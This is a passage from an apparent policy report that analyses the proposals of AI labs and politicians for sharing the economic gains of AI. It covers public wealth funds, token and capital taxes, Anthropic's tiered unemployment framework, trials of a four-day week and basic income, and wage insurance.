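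AI companies might grow, and Sanders expects the fund could eventually help guarantee health care, education and housing. Even if the companies became ten times as valuable, the payment would be only about $8,100. They would then be worth $140 trillion, nearly three times the $50 trillion at which Altman valued all US companies in 2021.

A fund that owned part of the whole economy could earn more. In the extreme 2030 scenario from Anthropic's economists, US capital income reaches $24.3 trillion. A tenth of that would be about $7,000 per resident, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. This is a good argument for OpenAI's broad fund, and for Altman's original proposal to tax land and companies of every kind. But the unanswered question of who would pay for the fund becomes more important, because a tenth of all capital would cost far more than 5% of the AI labs.

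The Sanders fund would also struggle to turn its shares into cash. Cameron calculates that a 5% dividend is about ten times what technology shares usually pay. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell about $350 billion of shares in the first year, nearly four times what Anthropic raised in its record offering. If it kept selling 5% of its holding every year, its stake in the companies would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years.

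Cameron thinks this exposes a contradiction between using the shares for control and using them for income. The two uses do conflict, but less than he suggests. The commission could keep most of its votes during the years when AI policy matters most and sell more shares later, or it could press mature companies to pay dividends. But it can't both promise large payments immediately and keep half of the votes indefinitely, unless the companies pay out money they would otherwise have spent on research and data centres.

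Cameron also doubts that the fund would be worth $7 trillion once investors knew that half of every company would go to a commission with the power to slow it down. The transfer itself would only change who owns the companies, but their total value would fall if investors expected the commission to hold back growth or feared that Congress would repeat the "one-time" tax. A 30% fall would reduce the payment at 4% from about $800 to about $570.

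### Risk and regulation

A fund full of AI shares would lose a lot if the AI boom collapsed. Sanders replies that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The Treasury would indeed have spent nothing on the shares, but the fund would own half of the companies, so the public would bear half of any fall in their value, and the payments families had come to rely on could shrink.

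A stronger defence of the fund is that, like other ownership measures, it works as insurance. If AI falls short of expectations and the shares fall, more people will still have jobs. This protection fails if AI replaces workers but competition drives down the labs' profits, because the gains would go to the firms and customers that use cheap AI. Holding a wider range of assets would reduce this risk, though perhaps by less than hoped, because the wider market also depends heavily on AI. Zuckerman reports that seven large technology companies with heavy investments in AI make up about a third of the S&P 500 index of large US companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022.

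Critics also worry about a state that regulates companies it partly owns. Axios gave the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion and give the government a financial reason to help the company grow. A safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $6 billion. With the $7 trillion fund, a similar fall across all the companies would cost the public $700 billion.

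The government already has an interest in corporate profits, since it taxes them at 21%, and it still regulates companies. But a large fund would make that interest more visible and concentrate it in a few firms. Norway limits the problem by buying small stakes in foreign companies. An American fund could hold non-voting shares under an independent manager, but then Sanders would lose the influence he wants.

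The conflict could also run the other way. A president who can approve or delay a company's products, or buy a stake in the company, can pressure it in several ways. The 5% idea became public days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, according to Tom's Hardware. This timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was trying to buy goodwill, but a company is always under some pressure when it offers its regulator a gift.

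Cameron asks why the government shouldn't regulate AI directly. Sanders told NPR, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026), that Congress had not passed one significant law to regulate AI. That explains his impatience with ordinary regulation, but the same Congress would have to pass his bill, which is much more radical.

### A disguised rescue?

Zuckerman suspects a public stake might benefit the companies more than the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent vast amounts of investors' money and struggled to make a profit. As a shareholder, the government might protect them from regulation and Chinese competition, or support them if private money ran out.

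OpenAI's record gives this some support. On 27 October 2025, the company sent the White House a letter proposing grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand data centres and the electricity grid, according to The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Denies Federal Guarantees Letter Shows OpenAI Requested*. On 5 November, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said a federal backstop could make AI infrastructure cheaper to finance. Altman rejected the idea the next day. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," he wrote in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions.

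Whether a public stake is a bailout depends partly on how the government gets the shares. If it buys new shares, public money goes into the company, and if the lab is short of cash, the purchase could easily be a bailout. Under the Sanders tax or OpenAI's 5% idea, labs would give up shares without receiving cash, so neither would be a bailout at the start.

The harder problem would come later, once millions of people received a yearly payment from AI shares. A government that let a major lab fail would then be cutting their income. Congress could forbid the fund from putting new money into companies it already owns, but a later Congress could repeal the ban. Another advantage of the broad fund is that owning the whole market would give the government less reason to save any one company.

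### People outside the United States

Most people who could lose work to AI are not American, and neither the Sanders fund nor OpenAI's would pay them. OpenAI's paper dealt mostly with the United States, though OpenAI acknowledged that the solutions "must ultimately be global", as The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reported. Leaving out other countries is harder to reconcile with Sanders's argument that AI comes from the collective knowledge of humanity, because by that reasoning Americans are only about 4% of the people with a claim to it.

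The practical reply is that Congress can tax American companies and answers to American voters. Other governments could tax AI sales in their own countries or buy shares in labs once those are publicly traded. Norway can do this easily, but a poor country with large debts can't, and it may lose the most if its call centres and back offices close.

Sharing the $7 trillion with the whole world would give each person about $850 in assets and $34 a year. That would mean little to most Americans but more to someone living on $2 a day, for whom $34 is about 17 days' income.

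## Taxes on AI and income support

A $7 trillion wealth fund that paid out 4% annually would give each American about $800 a year. Someone who has lost a salary needs far more, and needs it within weeks. Governments usually fund this support through taxes and pay it out as benefits, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both suggested changes to taxes and benefits. Congress would have to act on these suggestions, so they have reached the second stage of execution at most.

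### The token tax

A token tax is a tax on the sale or use of AI output, much of which companies bill for in tokens, or short pieces of text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested one in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Each time an AI company made money from someone using its model, perhaps 3% of that revenue would go to the government to redistribute. He acknowledged that this was "not in my economic interest".

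Others have gone further. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search engine DuckDuckGo, argued for a 10% surcharge, which The AI Daily Brief compared to what employers already pay in payroll taxes. In the summer of 2026, three House members introduced a bill with rates that rise with unemployment. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), while unemployment is 5% or less, an AI company would pay 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more. The money would create jobs in fields like construction, child care and elder care.

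The bill's 3% matches Amodei's figure, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI answered Fortune's questions about whether they supported such taxes. Their silence is weak evidence of opposition, though a company eager to pay would probably have answered.

A token tax discourages people from using AI by making it more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) argue in *The future of tax policy* that this does little harm if the tax works like a sales tax on consumers and exempts businesses that use AI to make something else. Without the exemption, the same tokens can be taxed more than once. Suppose a lab sells $100 of tokens to a software firm and pays a 3% tax, or $3. The firm builds them into a $150 service for an accountant and pays another $4.50. The total tax is $7.50, or 5% of the final price, while a lab that sold the whole service itself would have paid only $4.50.

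However, the exemption for business users would let a company replace its clerks with AI without paying the tax, while a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay would have to pay it. The exemption would also remove much of the tax revenue from labs that sell mainly to businesses.

The tax is also hard to define. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would put a price on "computational processing" and measure it in units of 10 kilobytes of data, which Leahey (2026), a tax commentator, considered an odd choice. Kilobytes measure the size of a file, not the work a computer does on it. A one-line maths question takes up less than a kilobyte but might take a model an hour to answer, while a photo can fill several hundred units. Companies could also avoid a tax on token sales by running a freely available model on their own machines.

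Electricity is easier to meter. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists an excise tax on data centres' energy among the ideas progressives were suggesting before the midterm elections. But an energy tax falls on the production of AI, regardless of who uses it. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing compute for a similar reason, comparing such a tax to one on steel during the industrial revolution.

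### Automated labour

In its April 2026 paper, OpenAI suggested exploring "taxes related to automated labor" but did not define them. The argument for such taxes is that the present tax system favours machines. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll tax on most wages, so a clerk with a $50,000 salary costs $53,825. Software that could do the job for $52,000 would cost more than the clerk's salary but still save the employer money. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made this argument in August 2026 when he called for taxes on tokens and robots, Osmonbekov reports.

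A tax on robots or on layoffs would offset this advantage but discourage investment that raises productivity. It would also be easy to avoid, because a new company could start without clerks and an established one could choose not to replace staff who leave. The American payroll evidence suggests that employers are already adjusting to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, which a layoff tax wouldn't cover. Such a tax might even reduce hiring further, since firms hire more cautiously when dismissing people is expensive.

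Cutting payroll taxes would remove the same bias without anyone having to define a robot, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

### Profits and capital gains

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI currently pay no federal corporate income tax because they are unprofitable. The large technology companies are profitable, but the figures Ramzanali cites put their effective federal tax rates below the official 21%: 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. One reason is that companies can immediately deduct the cost of much new equipment, such as chips.

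In principle, a profit tax need not discourage investment if it falls only on economic rents, which are returns beyond what investors needed to justify investing. Korinek and Lockwood mention monopoly profits from AI as a possible example. In practice, rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for risk. For example, the investors who might have made 100 times their money on OpenAI could easily have lost everything.

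Companies can also avoid the tax by assigning profit to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which is especially easy when the main asset is software. To prevent this, the tax scholar David Gamage proposes treating a multinational and its subsidiaries as a single company and dividing its profit according to where its customers are. If 40% of a lab's sales were American, the United States would tax 40% of its worldwide profit, wherever the lab recorded it.

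A capital gains tax falls on the rise in an asset's value when the owner sells it. Unlike a profit tax, it can raise money from the owners of a loss-making lab whose shares have soared. *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) reported that OpenAI proposed "higher taxes on capital gains at the top". The tax discourages people from selling, and they can avoid it by keeping their shares and borrowing against them, or by leaving them to heirs, who under American law aren't taxed on gains made before the owner's death. Shares given to charity also escape the tax, so the Anthropic co-founders' pledges, if they keep them, would exempt a good deal of AI wealth.

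### Anthropic's options and its framework

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) collected nine policy ideas from outside experts. Four were meant for nearly all scenarios: training grants to employers, tax incentives for retraining, tighter rules on corporate tax avoidance, and faster permits for data centres and power lines. For moderate disruption, the paper listed help for workers displaced by AI and taxes on tokens or compute. For the fastest change, it listed national wealth funds, a value-added tax and a low annual tax on business wealth.

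A value-added tax would keep the tax from piling up in the token example, because each firm subtracts the tax its suppliers have already paid. Nearly every other rich country has one.

Anthropic did not endorse the nine ideas as a group. The only one it said it had consistently advocated was faster permits, which would help it get data centres sooner. But it also wrote that token and compute taxes "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce its revenue.

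In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its own Economic Policy Framework, which divides its recommendations into three tiers according to how bad unemployment gets.

| Unemployment | What Anthropic recommends or is considering |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Capital accounts for all working-age adults, training grants, easier occupational licensing, better job matching, wage insurance and tax credits for keeping staff |
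| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, help for the hardest-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, limits on the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, more public jobs in care and similar work, and possibly basic income, wealth funds and new taxes |

The United States is in the first tier. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, when one of Anthropic's economists saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic wants the capital accounts to begin now because they need time to grow. It would first extend the existing federal accounts for children to young adults and workers in occupations exposed to AI, and let people withdraw money to retrain or move. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, but Anthropic would also allow shares in AI companies. It concedes that the accounts won't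 help much with job losses in the near term. At 5% a year, $1,000 takes about 14 years to double.

For the second tier, Anthropic relies mainly on unemployment insurance. The United States has had a program to extend benefits in downturns since 1970, but it can start late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Anthropic suggests an automatic extension in every state. It cites research that longer benefits during the 2008 recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. People who had used up their benefits, or who had never found a first job, would get monthly payments for basic needs, with more for those who took jobs in fields with worker shortages, such as health care.

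In the third tier, benefits would gradually stop reflecting what people used to earn. If benefits replace half of previous pay, a former lawyer on $160,000 gets $80,000 and a former cashier on $30,000 gets $15,000. That gap is easier to defend for six months than for ten years, when neither has much prospect of returning to work. Anthropic would move both toward the same minimum benefit, which would begin to resemble a basic income for people without jobs.

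Some measures that help in the first two tiers could do harm in the third. Paying employers to keep staff, for example, ties income more closely to having a job, which is counterproductive if there won't be enough jobs. Policymakers would therefore have to judge, while unemployment is still rising, whether the rise is temporary.

### When the support would start

Anthropic uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger because people understand it and governments measure it regularly. It also wants governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but gives no thresholds for these. The third tier has no precise threshold either. It refers to "historical peaks", which in the United States could mean almost 15%, as in April 2020, or about 25%, as in the Great Depression.

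In the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, unemployment reaches 11.9% in 2030, close to the second tier, and capital income is over $10 trillion higher than in the modest scenario. A government that watched only unemployment could keep treating this as a bad recession after a large part of national income had already moved from workers to owners.

OpenAI's version is more automatic. Income support, wage insurance and cash payments would expand without new legislation once AI-related job displacement passed set limits, and shrink again as the labour market recovered (Cabili, 2026, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*). This could avoid months of argument in Congress. But the trigger depends on knowing which jobs AI displaced, and economists don't yet agree whether AI or remote work explains the fall in junior hiring. A trigger based on the unemployment rate wouldn't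 require that knowledge, but it would also start the programme, and raise the tax in the House bill, during a recession unrelated to AI.

The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* makes a sensible case for helping all unemployed people, whether or not they can prove that AI took their jobs. OpenAI's heading for its proposal, "Adaptive safety nets that work for everyone", suggests it may agree. A trigger based on AI could then set when extra help begins, but not who gets it.

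OpenAI intends its safety net to be temporary. If human work never recovered, the safety net would either run indefinitely or end too soon, and OpenAI leaves long-term income mostly to its proposed wealth fund. Anthropic addresses a lasting loss of work more directly, but it writes in the framework that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that case.

### What the labs have offered to pay

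Anthropic has said more than OpenAI about paying for these measures. It wrote on its summary page for the framework that it was willing to help fund the responses it recommends, including ones that private firms don't usually finance, and in the framework itself that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share". Neither statement includes an amount, a tax rate or a date. The only definite sums are the $200 million research fund and $150 million fellowship programme it announced at the same time.

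Fortune ran the Associated Press's report under the headline *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). The headline overstates the proposal, in which Anthropic listed taxes on tokens, compute or AI revenue only as possible funding for the third tier, alongside capital gains and consumption taxes. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) similarly reported that Amodei had called on governments to tax AI companies. In his essay, he wrote that such taxes could finance a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

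Anthropic has become less specific about the token tax. Amodei suggested a 3% rate in May 2025, the company recommended further study that October, and by June 2026 the tax was one of several measures it might support in an emergency. The change may be innocent, since a chief executive can suggest ideas in an interview more freely than a company can in a policy document, and Korinek and Lockwood give good reasons for caution. But the tax had also become more expensive for Anthropic. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 3% of that would have been about $1 billion, nearly three times its two commitments combined.

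OpenAI named no rate for any of the taxes it suggested. Both companies list higher taxes on capital gains as a possibility, and OpenAI also lists higher taxes on corporate income. These taxes would also fall on rivals and their investors, so they would disadvantage a lab less than a voluntary payment would.

### What $25,000 a year would cost

If unemployment reached 10%, about 17 million of the 170 million people in the US labour force would be out of work, and paying each of them $25,000 a year would cost $425 billion. A 3% token tax on a lab with yearly revenue of $67 billion, about twice what Anthropic received in the first nine months of 2026, would raise about $2 billion, enough to pay 80,000 of them.

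The table shows the tax rate needed to raise the full $425 billion from each source. The last two rows use Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030.

| What the government taxes | Size (billions) | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of one large lab | $67 | 634% |
| Revenue of ten such labs | $670 | 63% |
| All US labour income | $20,100 | 2.1% |
| All US capital income | $24,300 | 1.7% |

A rich country can afford support on this scale, but a small tax on AI sales can't pay for it. Axios wrote that Amodei's token tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as he expected. At 3%, the tax would raise $1 trillion in a single year only if AI companies had $33 trillion in revenue, nearly the whole of US GDP in Anthropic's modest scenario for 2030. Trillions of dollars is more plausible as a total over several decades.

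A universal basic income is much more expensive than support for the unemployed. Paying $25,000 to each of 250 million adults would cost $6.25 trillion a year, about a quarter of all capital income in the extreme scenario. Taxes could recover part of this from people who still had good incomes, but the government would have to collect the money first.

Some critics doubt that governments need new taxes. ITIF (2026) calculates that labour's share of income, starting from about 57%, would have to fall by five percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined, because a growing economy enlarges the tax base. The Tax Foundation warns against designing taxes around the most extreme forecasts and prefers reforms that make sense however AI affects the economy.

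Anthropic's scenarios partly support them. Even in the extreme one, total wages hold up and there is more capital income to tax, so revenue would probably be higher. The case for shifting taxes toward capital in the next few years therefore depends more on the cost of supporting more people, and on who should bear it, than on a collapse in revenue. That would change if wages later fell toward zero.

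### Basic income and the OpenResearch trial

Before OpenAI had much revenue to share, Altman helped fund the largest American test of how people respond to a guaranteed income. OpenResearch recruited adults aged 21 to 40 from low-income households in Texas and Illinois. Starting in late 2020, it gave 1,000 randomly chosen participants $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. Another 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

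Eva Vivalt and her co-authors reported the effects on work in July 2024. Recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. Their income excluding the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, but with the payments they were still roughly $10,000 a year better off. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers found no sign that they had moved to better jobs. A companion health study found that stress and food insecurity fell, but the improvement faded after the first year. In a later revision of the employment paper, the loss of income was nearer $2,000 a year and the fall in employment almost four percentage points.

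People disagree about whether these effects are small. Working 1.3 hours less a week amounts to about eight extra days off a year, which isn't much for one person, but a whole country doing the same would lose output and tax revenue just when it had to pay for the scheme. Waldenström, a Swedish economist, warns that basic income and very progressive taxes could weaken the incentive to work.

This objection weakens as jobs become scarce. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, concludes that generous support generally discourages work only a little, and that this matters less if AI makes jobs scarce throughout the economy. When ten people apply for every vacancy, if one drops out, another can take the job. The trial can't show how people would behave if most had no job to return to, because it took place while employers were hiring and paid $1,000 a month, which was too little for most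 people to live on.

Altman has moved away from cash alone. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed payments would not be enough, and that he favoured public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", a share of computing power for everyone. This share would gain value if AI made compute more valuable, but people who needed cash for rent would have to sell it at that month's price.

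### Musk's universal high income

In April 2026, Elon Musk called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government", in a post quoted in the Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*. He repeated the idea at the White House in September, according to Stanciuc's *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (2026).

Musk argues that AI and robots would produce so much that the government could hand out money without causing inflation (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*). The argument has some merit. If an economy produces 10% more goods while total spending stays the same, prices tend to fall, so the government can give people some new money before prices rise above their original level.

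The size of the payments would depend on growth. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, output grows by about 15% in 2030, which might leave room for up to $17,000 per resident that year. With ordinary growth of 2%, the figure would be about $2,000. Both figures assume that nobody else spends more, but the owners of AI companies would be earning far more and would surely spend some of it. The payments would also work rather like a tax on people who hold cash, because without them prices would fall and everyone's savings would buy more.

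*Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (Colliander, 2026) reports that economists reject Musk's plan for universal high income. The plan has no stated payment, no tax and no bill in Congress, and xAI is not publicly known to have promised any money for it. Musk also doesn't consistently predict mass unemployment. *Elon Musk* (Hilotin, 2026) reports that he argued at the same White House event that AI would increase demand for human labour.

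### Countries that undercut one another

A country that taxes AI heavily may lose investment to one that doesn't. Suppose two neighbours each charge a data-centre tax that raises $1 billion a year. If one halves its rate and attracts most of the new building, it may collect more than before, while its neighbour loses tax revenue and construction jobs. The neighbour then has a reason to cut its own rate, and both can end up with less revenue than they started with. Ramzanali notes that American states already compete for data centres by offering tax breaks.

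International agreements help only if the large countries take part. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 to a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but the United States later secured an exemption for American multinationals from the agreement's main rules. Governments can also press one another to drop taxes. Canada withdrew its tax on digital services in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

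The danger is much smaller for taxes that depend on where the customer is, because a lab can't avoid them by building its data centre in another country. A token tax on sales to American users would apply wherever the computers were, and so would a value-added tax. Gamage's rule also taxes profits by where the customers are. Competition between countries is therefore a good reason to avoid taxing data centres heavily, but a weaker reason not to tax AI at all. Korinek and Lockwood still want countries to coordinate, because AI services cross borders easily and a seller with no local office can be hard to tax.

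### Late payments and lost standing

Support can also fail because it arrives late. During the pandemic, many states ran unemployment insurance on outdated computer systems. They took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments, according to Anthropic's framework. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* describes people waiting months for benefits and argues for repairing this system rather than creating special programmes for particular occupations. Both labs' automatic triggers would avoid the delay in Congress but would not speed up benefits offices. Modernising those offices costs little compared with $425 billion and would help in any recession.

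Money also doesn't replace everything people get from work. Amodei concedes this in the essay Anthropic released with the framework, calling the need for meaning, purpose and agency "ultimately more important" than the need for income. He thinks policy can't provide these directly and can only give society time to work them out. He is optimistic that society will, and points out that people still devote their lives to chess although machines play it better.

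Chess is a limited comparison because few people depend on it for their place in society. Anthropic proposes more publicly funded work in care and education, which is a more practical answer, and accepts that the value of work beyond income is a matter of judgement. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation offers to support research into when work provides meaning and how more people could have that.

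Work also gives people bargaining power. Amodei told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people "having leverage through creating economic value", and that he worried about what would happen without it. Workers can strike if an employer cuts their pay. People living on a basic income could vote against a government that cut it, but they would have no work to withhold.

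## Shorter working hours and slower job loss

Income support helps people after they have lost their jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have also suggested ways to keep more people in work. One is to cut everyone's hours so that the remaining work is spread over more people. Another is to slow job loss, without necessarily slowing AI development.

Slower job loss can help even if the same number of jobs are eventually lost. Suppose an insurer with 100 clerks will soon need only 80, and five clerks leave each year anyway. It would have to dismiss 15 people to make the change in one year, but none if it took four years. But it would also hire no new clerks during those four years, and much of the harm would fall on young people looking for a first job.

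### OpenAI's 32-hour week

OpenAI's April 2026 paper called for incentives for employers and unions to run "time-bound" pilots of a 32-hour week with no loss in pay, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Output and service levels would have to stay the same. If they did, workers would keep the reclaimed hours as a permanently shorter week, paid time off that they could save up, or both. OpenAI also suggested "benefits bonuses" tied to productivity gains.

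Suppose a bookkeeping firm has 100 employees who each earn $1,200 for a 40-hour week and together process 10,000 invoices a week. AI then lets them process 25% more per hour. The firm could use that gain in three ways.

| | Before AI | Shorter week | Fewer staff | More output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Hours per person | 40 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Invoices per week | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 12,500 |
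| Weekly pay bill | $120,000 | $120,000 | $96,000 | $120,000 |
| Labour cost per hour | $30 | $37.50 | $30 | $30 |
| Labour cost per invoice | $12 | $12 | $9.60 | $9.60 |

For the firm to break even on the shorter week, output per hour must rise by 25%, the same as hourly pay. The AI software adds to the firm's costs, so the gain must be somewhat larger in practice, about 31% if the software costs $60 a week per employee. With free software, a 10% gain would let the firm break even on a week of just over 36 hours.

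The pilots would protect existing jobs but create no new ones, since the same people would do the same work in less time. To create jobs, the firm would have to cut hours without a matching rise in productivity. It would then need 125 people to process the 10,000 invoices, and its pay bill would rise to $150,000. Economists often object to this kind of work-sharing because the amount of work isn't fixed, and employers buy fewer hours of labour when each hour costs more.

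A firm that breaks even on the shorter week can still lose customers to a competitor that dismisses staff instead. The firm that dismissed 20 people saves $2.40 per invoice, so it can cut its price by $2 and still earn more per invoice than before. As other firms copy it, the price falls further and most of the gain goes to customers. A firm with few competitors can more easily afford to share the gain with staff, but its owners can also keep the money. Staff are likely to get a share only if they are hard to replace or have a union strong enough to demand one.

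Happier staff would leave less often, which would make up some of the difference. If a fifth of employees normally leave each year and replacing each one costs half a year's pay, turnover costs the firm $12,000 a week. Halving turnover would save $6,000, a quarter of the $24,000 that its rival saved by cutting staff. The firm could also give smaller pay rises. If competitors raised pay by 3% a year and it gave no rises, its hourly pay would match theirs again after seven or eight years, but its staff would in effect have paid for their own free time. A government incentive of about $12,500 per employee per year could cover the gap instead.

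A law could apply the shorter week to every employer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano want a 32-hour week with no cut in weekly pay or benefits (Sataua, 2026, *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring*). Their proposal would stop American firms from undercutting one another in this way, though not foreign ones. It would also make human work 25% more expensive relative to AI, which would give an employer who was undecided about replacing a clerk a stronger reason to do it. Sanders introduced an earlier version in 2024, which Axios considered unlikely to get far in Congress (*The four-day workweek gets a new booster*, 2025).

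Less than four months after OpenAI published its proposal, Altman said on a podcast that technology had not brought the leisure people had long been promised, and that he didn't expect AI to change that. He thought people would be "much busier" than they had expected and would secretly enjoy it (Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to*). According to TechRadar, his explanation was that people like working and competing with one another. If he is right, many people would turn down a shorter week even if their employer could easily afford it, which is a separate obstacle from the one in the argument about prices. His remarks make it harder to believe that OpenAI will push for a shorter week, though a company can still propose something its chief executive doesn't expect to happen.

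Early evidence on hours partly supports him. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reported that ActivTrak, which sells staff-monitoring software, found that among 9,140 office workers, those who used AI had working days up to 90 minutes longer. The figures measure the span of the day rather than the hours worked, and busy people may simply be more likely to use AI. Separate research at Berkeley suggests that AI leads workers to take on more tasks.

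### What trials of a four-day week have found

Many employers have shortened the working week without relying on AI. In the largest trial, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2025, sociologist Wen Fan and her colleagues studied 2,896 employees at 141 companies in six countries. Each company had about eight weeks to reorganise its work, for example by dropping unnecessary meetings, before it cut hours at full pay for six months. Employees were surveyed before and after the change, and they reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Wellbeing was still high after 12 months, and more than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week.

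Fan and her colleagues also surveyed 285 employees whose hours did not change, and found no such improvement. Armitage, Souter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* that people whose hours fell the most reported the largest benefits. Both findings make it more likely that the shorter hours caused the improvement. But the companies volunteered, and a firm with many pointless meetings and an enthusiastic manager is more likely to sign up than a factory already running at full capacity. Employees also assessed themselves, and may have exaggerated the benefits because they wanted to keep the extra day off.

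The trial offers less evidence on output, which determines whether a firm can afford the change. Fan and her colleagues did not analyse company-wide productivity. Juliet Schor, an economist who studies four-day weeks, summed up the model as 100% of the pay, 80% of the time and 100% of the productivity. In an interview with the software company SAP, she said maintained productivity was the trial's assumption. The companies' decision to continue suggests they weren't losing much money, but that is indirect evidence about output.

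Armitage and colleagues report that revenue stayed stable across the companies in a 2022 British trial of a shorter working week, while staff turnover fell by 57%. A German trial in 2024 found no significant change in revenue or profit. One English council maintained or improved 22 of its 24 performance measures and saved a net £371,500 in a year. These results are good evidence that a willing employer can often shorten the week without serious harm, but weaker evidence about a typical employer, because many of the trials had small samples and few or no comparison groups.

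The shorter week has also failed at some companies. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that Bolt reversed its policy, citing gaps in execution, and that the British web-hosting firm Krystal ended its trial after backlogs in customer service. Work that requires someone to be present is harder to fit into fewer hours. *Evaluation of a Reduced Work Schedule and Housing Authority Employee Wellbeing* found that staff who dealt with clients and staff in leadership roles had trouble making full use of their shorter hours.

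The trials provide little evidence of what firms would do with gains from AI. Much of the time saved came from better organisation, such as cancelling unnecessary meetings, and a company can make those savings only once. The trials also mostly compared each employer with its own past performance. The bookkeeping firm with the shorter week would look successful by that measure because its output and its cost per invoice haven't changed, but its labour cost per invoice would still be 25% higher than that of the rival that used the same AI to cut staff.

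### Wage insurance, tax credits and retraining

Anthropic recommends several measures to help people stay in work or return to it while unemployment is still around 5%. One is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. If a claims handler on $60,000 became a teaching assistant on $40,000 and the insurance covered half the difference, she would receive an extra $10,000 a year. This would give her a reason to take the new job sooner, though it wouldn't stop her old employer from dismissing her.

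Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance pays for itself by reducing spending on unemployment benefits and raising income tax revenue, but acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The payments would be capped and temporary, so they suit someone who can work her way back up in a new career. They would do much less for people whose whole occupation had become permanently worse paid, and nothing for those who couldn't find any job.

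Retention tax credits would discourage dismissals more directly. A company that adopted AI would pay less tax for several years if it moved workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. OpenAI has a similar idea, which The Decoder describes as wage-linked incentives for companies that keep and train their workers.

The bookkeeping firm in the earlier example saves $62,400 a year for each person it dismisses. If it could instead move them to chasing late payments for clients, which would bring in $45,000 per person, a credit of $17,400 each would make the two choices equally profitable. But if the government couldn't tell which jobs were at risk and paid the credit for all 100 employees, it would spend $1.74 million to save 20 jobs, or $87,000 per job, which is more than the salary.

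Limiting the retention credit to people who change roles avoids most of this waste, but gives companies a reason to invent new job titles. Anthropic acknowledges that such incentives risk fraud and non-compliance, and can keep unproductive firms in business. The credit also doesn't help graduates who were never hired.

There is still little evidence for retention tax credits. In its call for research proposals, Anthropic describes what we know about AI in the workplace as "observational and short-term" and warns that policies such as these credits will be poorly informed without field experiments. Recommending the credits before running the experiments is defensible if waiting is riskier, but the recommendation is tentative.

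Researchers have tested retraining far more thoroughly and found modest benefits. A review by Anthropic combined 56 randomised US studies. For each person offered a place, training cost about $13,000 and raised earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. It put two or three more people in work for every 100 offered a place. The government recovered more than half of its spending through taxes and lower benefits. Shorter programmes tied to particular employers and industries have produced larger gains. Anthropic's framework favours these programmes, but they help only if the employers still need people afterwards.

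If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support regulation and incentives to control how quickly firms displace workers. It insists that the rules apply to everyone, because "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market" to the others. The bookkeeping firm faces the same problem. Amodei accepts that pro-employment policies would make the economy less efficient, but expects AI's productivity gains to make up for the loss. Some large employers are also open to slowing job losses. Angelo reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, thinks the government should be able to block layoffs caused by AI.

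### How Anthropic advises its customers

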